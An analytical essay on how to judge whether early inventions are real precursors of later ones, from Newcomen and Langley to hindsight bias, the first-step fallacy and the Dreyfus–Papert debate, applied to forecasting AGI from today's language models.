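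A later machine can also depend on an earlier one in ways that comparing the two would never show. Lemley cites a paper by George Selgin and John Turner, who suggest that Watt's patent on his condenser may have hastened the high-pressure engine. Rivals who could not use Watt's design had a reason to revive the high-pressure design, which worked without a condenser and which most engineers thought obsolete.

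### A dead end that was good evidence

In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered aircraft. *Scientific American* wrote in 1904 that they had made several flights of more than half a mile, the first by any free machine under its own power. The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 went less than a third as far, 852 feet, but with a pilot aboard.

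Observational Epidemiology's *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025), a blog post that quotes the magazine, calls steam a dead end in aviation and suggests that large language models are another, a fine piece of engineering that something better will replace before it has much impact.

Steam was certainly a dead end, since the Wrights flew with a petrol engine and Langley himself switched to petrol for his man-carrying machine, which fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights' wings and controls were nothing like Langley's. They also depended on him very little, since they learned much more from other people's gliders and their own wind tunnel. Langley has a better claim to be a precursor by descent. When Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian for information in 1899, it sent him several pamphlets, including one by Langley. Wilbur later said that knowing the head of such an institution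 believed in human flight had helped the brothers to start.

Langley's work does best on the test of prediction. Before 1896, a doubter could still argue that no engine was light enough to keep itself and a pair of wings in the air. Langley's half-mile flights that year removed this objection. Anyone who then raised their estimate of the probability of manned flight within ten years was right to do so, even if they wrongly expected the aircraft to run on steam.

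Even if sceptics are right that language models are like steam planes, that is no reason to expect a long wait for AGI. In aviation, the replacement came in under eight years. We can't predict when AGI will arrive from one case, and someone other than the Wrights might have taken much longer to solve control. The comparison is worse news for investors, the blog's main concern, because investing in steam planes doesn't necessarily give them a stake in what replaces them.

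### Why the steps may not look like the goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley give a general argument for distrusting resemblance in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). They claim that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps towards a distant goal often look nothing like it, as a flatworm looks nothing like a human being, so a search that keeps whatever most resembles the goal will discard the steps it needs.

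They apply this to technology too. Technology as a whole has no final goal, and people with many different aims build on what already exists. Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, uses the vacuum tube as an example. The people who developed it were not trying to build computers, and someone who wanted a computer in the nineteenth century would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

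Their experiments use simulated robots in mazes. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave each robot a small neural network to steer it, six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. A program bred the networks by changing them at random, scoring the results and keeping the high scorers as parents. In the ordinary version the score was

f = b − d,

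where d is the distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the other version, called novelty search, the score ignored the goal:

ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

Here each d is the distance from the robot's finishing point to one of the k nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present. A robot scored well if it finished where few had before. The program also checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

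| Maze | Solved when rewarding closeness | Solved when rewarding novelty | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, some dead ends pass close to the goal, while the open route first leads away from it. Rewarding closeness to the goal filled the dead ends with robots and worked no better than selecting parents at random. Even in the medium maze, it took an average of 56,334 trials, about three times the 18,274 that novelty search took. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) includes an even harder maze, in which rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48.

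The walls mattered a great deal because, once two of them were gone, a robot could score for novelty just by wandering across empty ground in a slightly new direction. Lehman and Stanley also compared the methods on 360 random mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them, but every method did worse as the shortest path to the goal grew longer, and none reliably solved many of the longest. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search is not a sure way to reach a specific distant goal.

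Another experiment used Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like from a small set of variations. Visitors can continue from one another's work, and the site records the whole family tree. One line of pictures passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and after 74 generations it produced a convincing skull, though none of the people involved had been aiming for one.

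Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six of the site's pictures. They used the same breeding software, but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target. In 20 runs per target, the software reproduced the simplest picture 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once. It never reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or the skull. The skull's original line had needed at most 1,110 candidates (74 generations of 15 pictures), while each failed run went through 4.5 million (30,000 generations of 150).

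That comparison is biased in the visitors' favour, because the skull is famous for having turned out well and nobody had named it in advance. It is a bit like noticing that somebody won the lottery with a single ticket, then buying millions of tickets in the hope of matching the same number. Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this objection and reply that the site's real result is a steady supply of interesting pictures, whichever they happen to be. I think that is a fair defence of the method, but it gives a forecaster reason to expect surprises without a way to tell which ones.

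Engineers also know more than a score for how close they are to the goal. They can work out why a machine fails and choose a nearer goal. Smeaton aimed to improve a single number, duty, and nearly doubled it. Newcomen set out to drain mines and the Wrights set out to fly, and they all succeeded. The maze experiments can't show that such efforts are hopeless, especially because Lehman and Stanley chose the hard maze for its misleading dead ends.

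A more modest version of the claim fits the history of steam. Many of the ingredients of a difficult invention come from people pursuing other goals. Torricelli, for example, helped make the piston engine possible by explaining why suction pumps failed. Resemblance to the eventual invention is therefore weak evidence about whether something is a precursor. A chatbot's human manner does not make it a precursor of AGI, and a real precursor might have no human manner at all.

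### Seven steps compared

The scores in this table are judgements, and each one holds only for the later device named beside it.

| Early step | Later device | Descent | Retention | Dependence | Prediction at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeolipile, 1st century | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Weak | Only the use of steam | None visible | Very weak |
| Savery's pump, 1698 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Disputed | Partial: condensing steam, but no piston | Probably little | Strong |
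| Langley's steam aircraft, 1896 | The Wrights' aircraft, 1903 | Some | Very little | Little | Strong |
| Jacquard's punched cards, about 1804 | Electronic computers, 1940s | Yes, partly indirect | Yes, into the 1970s | Little | Very weak |
| Vacuum tube (triode), 1906 | Electronic computers, 1940s | Yes | Yes, until about 1960 | Strong | Weak |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Language models of 2026 | Very little | No | None visible | Weak |
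| Transformer, 2017 | Language models of 2026 | Yes | Yes, in most | Uncertain | Moderate |

Punched cards score low on dependence because paper tape could do the same job, but the vacuum tube scores high because computers in the 1940s would have been slow without it. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in Berlin by 1941 that used telephone relays, but a relay takes thousandths of a second to switch and a tube can do it in millionths.

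IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its builders had largely written and tuned for chess. Weber groups it with "brittle, single-purpose AIs". Language models learn from text and contain none of Deep Blue's chess machinery. A spectator in 1997 had good reason to expect strong machines in similar games, but little reason to expect one that could write an essay.

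The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model weigh each word of a passage against the others, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. The researchers were mainly working on translation, so the transformer is another part that people borrowed for a wider use. Its dependence score is uncertain because other designs for handling text already existed, and nobody knows how far they would have got with the same money and effort. In 2017 an observer could see that the transformer translated better after less training. That was some evidence that language software in general would improve, but hardly a basis for predicting today's coding agents.

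If AGI is the later device, the transformer's row would be mostly blank. The tests of descent, retention and dependence all compare an early step with a later device that already exists, and nobody can yet inspect an AGI to see how much of today's AI it kept. Sceptics and enthusiasts who argue over whether language models are "really" a precursor are often trying to answer these tests before there is an AGI to examine.

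Prediction is the only test that is useful before the later technology exists, and it often disagrees with the other tests. Punched cards were part of the computer's ancestry, but a weaver in 1804 had no reason to expect computers. Langley's engines were a good reason to expect that someone would fly, even though later aircraft used almost nothing from them.

To apply the test, a forecaster has to name the later capability and a date, and say which obstacle the early step removed and which remain. Savery showed that steam could raise water in a machine people would buy, and Langley showed that an engine could lift its own weight. Safely raising water from the bottom of a deep mine and controlling an aircraft with a pilot had still to be shown. With AI, the forecaster would have to say what a new system can do that earlier ones could not, and whether the lack of that ability was one of the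 obstacles to AGI.

The forecaster then needs other cases in which someone removed a comparable obstacle, including cases that led nowhere. Clément Ader's steam aeroplane briefly left the ground in France in 1890, and Hiram Maxim's lifted from its rails in England in 1894. These and Langley's steam aircraft all came shortly before the same success, manned flight, so they count as roughly one case for a base rate. The other cases have to come from other technologies.

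## How hindsight straightens the past

A forecaster who searches histories of technology for early steps that led nowhere will find fewer than there were. Most popular histories follow a single line of steps to the known outcome and leave out the other branches. Few of their writers mean to mislead, but people judge the past differently once they know how it turned out, failed machines leave fewer traces than successful ones, and storytellers often have a reason to favor the winner.

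### Judging the past when the ending is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments with students in Israel and published them in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003).

Each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought well in their own mountains, and the British suffered several small defeats. The student then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group.

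| Outcome | Average probability, ending not given | Average probability, this ending given |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment using four events, for a total of 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. But only about 2% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

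The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a scale of one to seven. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Readers see a defeat as a more important lesson if they believe the army went on to win. In the same way, a writer who knows about Newcomen's engine will find some old experiments with air pressure important and others not worth mentioning.

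Some of this could be legitimate learning. A reader who finds out that an army like the Gurkhas' won has learned something about such armies and should raise the estimate. Fischhoff's second experiment is harder to explain this way. He gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it, so the ending should not have changed their answers. They still overrated the given outcome by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. People who try to imagine what an observer in 1712 could have foreseen face much the same task.

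Learning and bias can also happen together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned some true values made better estimates for new cases, but also remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they had been.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the overall effect small, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are closer than they look. With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of

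d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35.

If judgements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't in about 61% of random pairings. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran it with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). Seda and colleagues ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small one of 0.12 (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025). FORRT's register of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failure from 2024. So hindsight bias is a moderate tilt in the average judgement that doesn't show up every time, and naming it isn't enough to dismiss someone's account of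 history.

Hindsight bias is probably stronger when the events make a good story. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, separate three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The second matters most for old technologies, since nobody alive today made a forecast about Newcomen's engine. That belief grows when people can fit the events into a coherent explanation. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people who watched an animated reconstruction of a road accident showed more than twice the bias of people who had text and a diagram. In another, people estimated the likely outcome of an event as they watched it unfold. They later remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well, but thought all of it had happened earlier than it did.

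It's less clear that seeing the past as obvious makes people overconfident about the future. Roese and Vohs list overconfidence as a major consequence of hindsight bias, but Silverstein (2025) wrote in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* that he knew of no empirical evidence for this.

### Imagining other endings

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might do some good.

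Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to explain how events could have gone differently. They cite a study of physicians who read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis and then judged how likely it had seemed. Physicians who first had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis still showed some bias, but less. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Most people can think of two other ways a story might have ended but struggle to think of ten, and they may take the struggle as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

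Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, report smaller effects than other studies. The average covers more than one method, so one of them may work, but the result is a reason not to expect much from such attempts.

Imagining alternatives can also go too far. Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001, online 2017). Those with a strong theory of history tended to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. It's reasonable to ask whether someone could have got from de Caus's fountain to a piston engine without Torricelli, but not to conclude that every clever fountain-maker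 came close to starting the industrial revolution.

### The failures that nobody counts

Even a reader with perfect judgement would be misled by a record that left out most of the failures. Suppose inventors build 1,000 early devices, and 20 of them lead to something. Historians who trace the successes backwards will find an ancestor every time, 20 out of 20. But somebody at the time who picked up one of the devices had only a

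20 / 1,000 = 2%

chance of holding an ancestor. "Every great machine began as a toy like this" can be perfectly true while a toy like this almost never becomes a great machine.

A reader could correct for this if the histories described all 1,000 devices, but they don't. Suppose they cover all 20 successes and one in ten of the 980 failures, which is 98. Someone who reads every history will count 20 successes among 118 devices, or 17%, more than eight times the true rate of 2%. To correct the error, the reader has to know how much more likely the histories were to include a success than a failure. I assumed a ratio of ten to one, but nobody knows the real ratio for steam.

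Sceptics can misuse the 2% too. It applies to one device chosen at random, not to the whole field. If someone picks 50 of the devices at random, the chance that at least one of them will lead to something is about

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

So someone can consistently doubt that any particular approach to AI will lead to AGI and still expect that one of them will. Having more approaches improves the odds most when they would fail for separate reasons. Fifty variations on the same design add little if the same missing idea blocks them all.

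### Histories written from the end

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave this habit its best-known name in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were the English party that championed Parliament and Protestantism. Butterfield complained that historians who shared their outlook divided the people of the past into friends and enemies of progress, and wrote a story that was "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". In one of his examples, Whig historians credited Martin Luther with religious liberty, though Luther had not been trying to bring it about. Butterfield thought it came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, and was an outcome neither side had wanted.

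Looking for the origins of the steam engine becomes misleading when we assume that people in the past were trying to build one. De Caus was making fountains, so his work shouldn't be described as a failed attempt at an engine. A forecaster can still reasonably ask where the steam engine came from, and historians have to choose what to include.

Watt's reputation changed in this way. The University of Pittsburgh Press, introducing a book by the historian David Philip Miller, describes Watt as an influential chemist in his own time. Miller argues that Watt's understanding of the engine relied on chemistry. In the nineteenth century, scientists moved the study of heat into physics. Watt then came to look like an early contributor to thermodynamics, a science founded after his death.

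Some historians have defended ignoring what might have been. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled that E. H. Carr dismissed such questions as a parlour game. Carr thought historians should work out why events had to unfold as they did, which Tetlock called "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". Tetlock sided with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who saw that anyone who names a cause is also claiming something about what would have happened without it.

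The bicycle is the standard example of a technology whose history has been retold to include the rival designs. In the usual account, the heavy "boneshaker" of the 1860s led to the high-wheeler of the 1870s, with its enormous front wheel, then to Harry Lawson's chain-driven Bicyclette in 1879, and then to the low "safety" bicycle that people still ride. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, two sociologists of technology, challenged this linear account in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They added rivals such as the Facile, the Xtraordinary and the Star, and asked who wanted each machine and what for.

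In the line, the high-wheeler looks like a strange detour. At the time it made good sense, because the pedals were fixed to the front wheel. One turn of the pedals on a 54-inch wheel took the rider

π × 54 ≈ 170 inches,

or about 14 feet, against less than eight feet on a 30-inch wheel. It was a fast machine, and athletic young men also liked it because it was dangerous. Many women and older riders disliked it for the same reason. Pinch and Bijker argue that these groups were in effect judging two different machines, one for showing off and one that could break your neck.

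Lawson's Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like the turning point, sold badly. According to Pinch and Bijker, the safety bicycle took 19 years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the settled design. Air tyres helped because they made bicycles faster, although John Dunlop had introduced them in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't much mind vibration, and they laughed at the tyres until riders who used them began to win races.

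In 2002 the bicycle historian Nick Clayton accused Pinch and Bijker of getting facts wrong by relying on unreliable older histories, so some of their details may need correcting. It is still clear that several designs were competing, and that a forecaster in 1880 who went by sales would have bet on the high-wheeler.

### Watt and the kettle

The best-known story in the history of steam leads straight from a tea kettle to the industrial revolution. In 1798, when Watt was 62 and famous, his cousin Marion Campbell (born Muirhead) recorded her memories of his youth. In one, his aunt scolds him for idling at the tea table. He has spent the last hour taking the lid off the kettle and putting it back, and holding a cup or a silver spoon in the steam to watch the drops form.

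Watt's son, James Watt junior, worked hard to promote his father's reputation and supplied material to the French astronomer François Arago. Arago told the kettle story in a eulogy of Watt that he read to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1834 and published in 1839. He described the boy at the kettle as already the great engineer, preparing for the discoveries that would make him immortal.

Painters also depicted the scene. Mahon (2015), in *Craft, science, early industry*, describes a popular picture by Robert William Buss in which the aunt looks on, puzzled and disapproving. The picture is ironic only because we know, as she doesn't, that the boy will grow up to transform the steam engine.

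Newcomen's first engine was working 24 years before Watt was born, so Watt can't have invented the steam engine after seeing steam lift a kettle lid and realising how powerful it was, as the usual moral has it. He invented the separate condenser, about fifteen years after his supposed afternoon with the kettle, while trying to fix a fault in a model engine. The rattling lid also does little to explain the physics of his invention, because it shows steam pushing, whereas Watt found a better way to condense it. Campbell's version, with its spoon and drops of water, is closer to the truth than the legend that grew out of it.

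*James Watt*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, treats the kettle story as about as credible as the one about George Washington and the cherry tree. Yet it introduces the young Watt as the "future inventor of the steam engine", repeating the main mistake that the legend has spread.

The story of Watt and the kettle may be partly true. The Newcomen Society's *The Aunt with the Kettle*, by Phil Legg, summarises research by the historian Frances Green, who identifies the aunt as Margaret Muirhead, the wife of Watt's uncle John. Watt often stayed with the couple in the Gorbals, then a village beside Glasgow, and Green thinks he played with the kettle's steam more than once. She also found that later writers made the setting grander by giving John Muirhead a country estate, which he bought only in 1766 and never lived on. His house probably looked out on his builder's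 yard, with the local jail beyond.

Green's evidence makes it more believable that the teenage Watt held a spoon over a kettle in the Gorbals, but it doesn't show that this had anything to do with the condenser. Plenty of children have played with steam, and if Watt hadn't become famous, his cousin would have had little reason to remember it half a century later.

### Sceptics who turned out to be wrong

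AI enthusiasts often quote experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Lists of these quotations have the same flaw as collections of successful precursors, because the compilers choose what to include after learning the outcome. Two of the most popular of these quotations are also more complicated than they seem.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day *The Times* reported him as saying that bombarding atoms was a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

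He had good grounds for the part about efficiency. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at Rutherford's laboratory by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, roughly one proton in a billion had any effect. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but the billion protons needed to get it had cost

10⁹ × 250,000 = 250 trillion electronvolts,

which is about 15 million times as much. Rutherford's mistake was to go from this method to the transformation of atoms in general. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a reaction that releases more neutrons can keep itself going. Leo Szilard described such a chain reaction in a patent application in 1934, and Enrico Fermi's team produced one in uranium in December 1942, nine years after the speech. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took atomic energy more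 seriously in private than he let on in public.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, when he was the most celebrated pilot in the world, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, gives the prediction as "not within a thousand years". Wilbur very likely did say something gloomy on the way home from a bad summer of gliding, but nobody wrote down the number at the time.

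A lecture he gave in Chicago that September is better evidence of what he thought. He told the engineers there that the main problem left was balancing and steering, and that once someone had solved it the age of flying machines would have arrived. The brothers' gliders had produced much less lift than they expected that summer, partly because a standard figure for air pressure was about 50% too high. The figure is usually credited to John Smeaton, who also tested the Newcastle engines. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and began to make their own tables.

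In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky pairs Wilbur Wright with Fermi, who in 1939 was about 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible. Yudkowsky claims that major developments very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who are about to make them. People also said flight was decades away when it really was, so he doesn't treat a forecast of fifty years as a sign that something is about to happen. He argues that things look much the same to people at the time whether a development is near or far off, so we can't count on a clear and widely accepted warning before AGI.

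One good example is enough to show that an expert can be close to success without knowing it, and Wilbur's probably qualifies even if the number is wrong. Fermi's is weaker, because a 90% chance of failure leaves a 10% chance of success, and things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. To support "very often", Yudkowsky would also need to count the sceptics who were right, and hardly anyone collects those cases. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Those who doubted him about fusion power were right, but they don't appear in the books of famous predictions.

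A made-up example shows why a fuller collection would be useful. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and hears an expert say it is decades away. Suppose also that experts say this in 95% of the cases where the technology is not close. If they also say it in 80% of the cases where it is close, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84, and the forecast should fall only to about 17%. That would be close to Yudkowsky's view. If they say it in only 40% of the cases where the technology is close, the forecast should fall to about 10%, and the expert is worth listening to. We can't learn which figure is nearer the truth from a list of sceptics who were wrong, because it leaves out the experts who saw the technology coming.

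## The first-step fallacy and its critics

Sceptics can also give up their doubts too soon. In October 1967 the Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel planned to tell a cybernetics conference that a computer might play the first six or seven moves of a chess game well and still be unable to play the rest. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the conference that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel gave his talk anyway, but added that he seemed to have been wrong.

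Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes a game that Bar-Hillel later played against the program at MIT. The program made its opening moves by the book, taking about a second for each. At the tenth move Bar-Hillel, fed up with the game, played something no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that Bar-Hillel was clearly going to win.

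The mistake he had meant to warn the conference about is now usually called the first-step fallacy. It consists of taking early success as evidence of steady progress toward the final goal, without showing that the approach can reach it. Greenblatt's program is a good example. Anyone can play good opening moves by following a book, so those moves were little evidence of how the program would play without one.

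### From a short step to a wrong road

Bar-Hillel had learned his caution from machine translation. He organised the first international conference on the subject in 1952 and later concluded that computers could translate well only when the material was simple or somebody had simplified it. He came to think that getting a computer to do something badly for the first time is much easier than getting it from there to doing the thing well, but that people who had taken the first step tended to regard the rest as "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability".

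Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI, quotes that remark in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) and calls it too generous, because Bar-Hillel accepted that the first step was at least in the right direction. Dreyfus argues that claiming to have taken even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that "by further such steps one could eventually reach one's goal".

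One of his examples was a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of words. It held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky estimated that it contained a few hundred facts, and that great intelligence would need about a million. If we take "a few hundred" to be 300, the program had

300 / 1,000,000 = 0.03%

of the facts it needed. That could still have been a real start, if adding facts made the program steadily more capable. But Minsky admitted that programs of this kind would bog down as their files grew, and that nobody knew how Quillian's methods would cope with a larger store. Dreyfus wanted to know whether the data would grow in proportion to the number of new entries or exponentially. Without an answer, he saw no way to tell a small step forward from a step in the wrong direction.

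His argument has two premises and a modest conclusion:

1. An early success is progress towards a goal only if further steps of the same kind would reach it.
2. The success alone does not show that they would.
3. Anyone who forecasts the goal from the success therefore needs some other reason to think that the path gets there.

Both premises are hard to reject. But the argument doesn't show that the path fails or that the goal is far away. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1992 that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible. He thought it had reached a dead end, which is a claim about its record.

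In a 2012 paper, Hubert Dreyfus described the fallacy as the belief that AI has been "inching along a continuum" since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, had compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the Moon. Dreyfus added that anyone who calls an achievement a first step has assumed that there is a successful last one.

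*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects examples of AI systems being described as steps toward a larger goal. Journalists and companies had called Deep Blue "the first step of an AI revolution", IBM's question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". If the goal is the language models of 2026, Deep Blue and Watson contributed very little, whereas GPT-3 is a direct ancestor. All three were described in similar terms, so readers could not have used the descriptions to tell which system later ones would build on.

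Mitchell also gives two reasons why a success may be smaller than it looks. First, programs can find shortcuts, using statistical patterns in the test questions to answer correctly without the skill the test is named after. By 2021 machines had beaten people on several tests of reading comprehension, but she argued that they were still far from reading as people do. Second, people are bad at judging which tasks are hard. Chess and algebra feel difficult because we do them consciously, while walking down a crowded pavement feels easy because the ability evolved over a very long time. Many of AI's achievements may therefore have been easy for a machine all along.

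Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on spotting nonsense about AI, apply the charge to large language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*, written in early 2025. They describe the fallacy as the idea that surprising recent progress makes greater progress in the near future inevitable. That idea is easier to refute than the view Dreyfus attacked, since one can find recent progress encouraging without calling anything inevitable. But they also make testable claims about what they expect to stop language models.

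### Brooks and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks makes a version of the same argument but concedes that AI has arrived. He compares AI research from 1956 onward to early flight in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, around 2010, to an engine light enough for powered flight. Human-level intelligence, in his analogy, is on the Moon. Wings need air, so getting there requires rockets, which work on different principles.

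Brooks adds that we don't know how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard it would be to leave the ground even with the right kind of machine. A planet with twice the Earth's diameter and the same density would have twice the gravity at its surface, and a rocket would need twice the speed to reach orbit. The effect on the rocket is much more than double. Ignoring air resistance, the mass at launch for each tonne that reaches orbit is

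e^(v / u),

where v is the speed needed and u is the speed of the exhaust. With 7.9 kilometres a second for the Earth and 4.4 for a good hydrogen engine, the answer is about 6 tonnes. On the planet of twice the diameter it is about 36 tonnes, and on one of four times the diameter about 1,300. Engineers with the same engine could find spaceflight routine or hopeless depending on a number that they had no part in choosing. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough chemistry and physics to say which, and Brooks thinks we are in that position with intelligence.

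He says openly that he started with the belief that human-level AI was a very long way off and then looked for an analogy that fitted it. So the analogy explains his belief but is not extra evidence for it. His confidence that the Moon will stay out of reach "for a long, long time" is also hard to reconcile with his uncertainty about the gravity well, because if nobody knows how deep the well is, it might be shallow.

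A commenter on Brooks's essay points out that there is nothing useful between an aeroplane's highest altitude and the Moon, whereas there are plenty of useful machines between today's AI and a human mind. The commenter prefers a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that living things contained a vital force and that chemists could never make the molecules found in them. Chemists then made more and more of those molecules and never found such a force. This is a fair alternative, but it too depends on a disputed assumption, namely that a mind can be built up piece by piece.

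### Papert's reply

Papert answered Dreyfus at length in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which is rude and often funny. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat a program. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, which beat him badly. When a newsletter printed the game next to his remark about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made the remark if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

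The program that beat Dreyfus was the same one that played badly against Bar-Hillel, so it could play chess but had serious weaknesses. Papert thought this was normal for a young technology and that Dreyfus couldn't see it because he asked only yes-or-no questions. A better question is how well a machine of a given size can do something. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible digital computers from a few small programs on tiny machines, some of them probably full of bugs. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory had no room for a number between "twenty" and "enormous".

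The memo sorts the things that might hold AI back into four kinds of barrier:

- Turing barriers: no finite machine can do the task at all.
- Theory barriers: nobody yet knows how to do it.
- Economic barriers: somebody has an idea, but trying it costs too much.
- People barriers: there are too few talented people to do the work.

Papert thought Dreyfus had mistaken economic and people barriers for a Turing barrier. As an example of an economic barrier, he imagined a project that needed a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, which is a small fraction of the memory in a cheap phone today. He was right that a failure on a small machine is little evidence of how a large one would perform, and the price of computing has since fallen enormously.

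But a bigger machine helps only if the approach is right, and Papert gave no reason to think that his was. In the same memo he made fun of the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Modern neural networks are close to that description, since they begin with random connection strengths that training then adjusts. The extra computing power eventually helped this kind of research most.

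Dreyfus's record is no better. He was largely right that the rule-based programs of the 1960s were not early versions of what came later, and by 1992 he was describing neural networks as a more plausible alternative. But in 1967 he had claimed that no digital computer could produce intelligent behaviour, and today's neural networks run on digital computers.

Papert's other argument concerned what to look for in a first step. He said that judging Greenblatt's program by its chess was like judging the Wrights' Flyer by the twelve seconds of its first flight. The Flyer mattered because the brothers had stopped trying to build an aircraft that balanced itself and had built one that a pilot could control. Similarly, Greenblatt had written a program that its programmers could easily understand and change. Spectators would notice neither advance. However, they are just as unlikely to notice when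 an impressive demonstration has no such advance behind it.

### The argument from brains and from learning

Dreyfus asked for a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Scott Alexander offers one at Astral Codex Ten by comparing human brains to scaled-up rat brains. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 430 times as many as a rat, which has about 200 million. If growth alone explained the difference in intelligence, intelligence would be a continuum after all.

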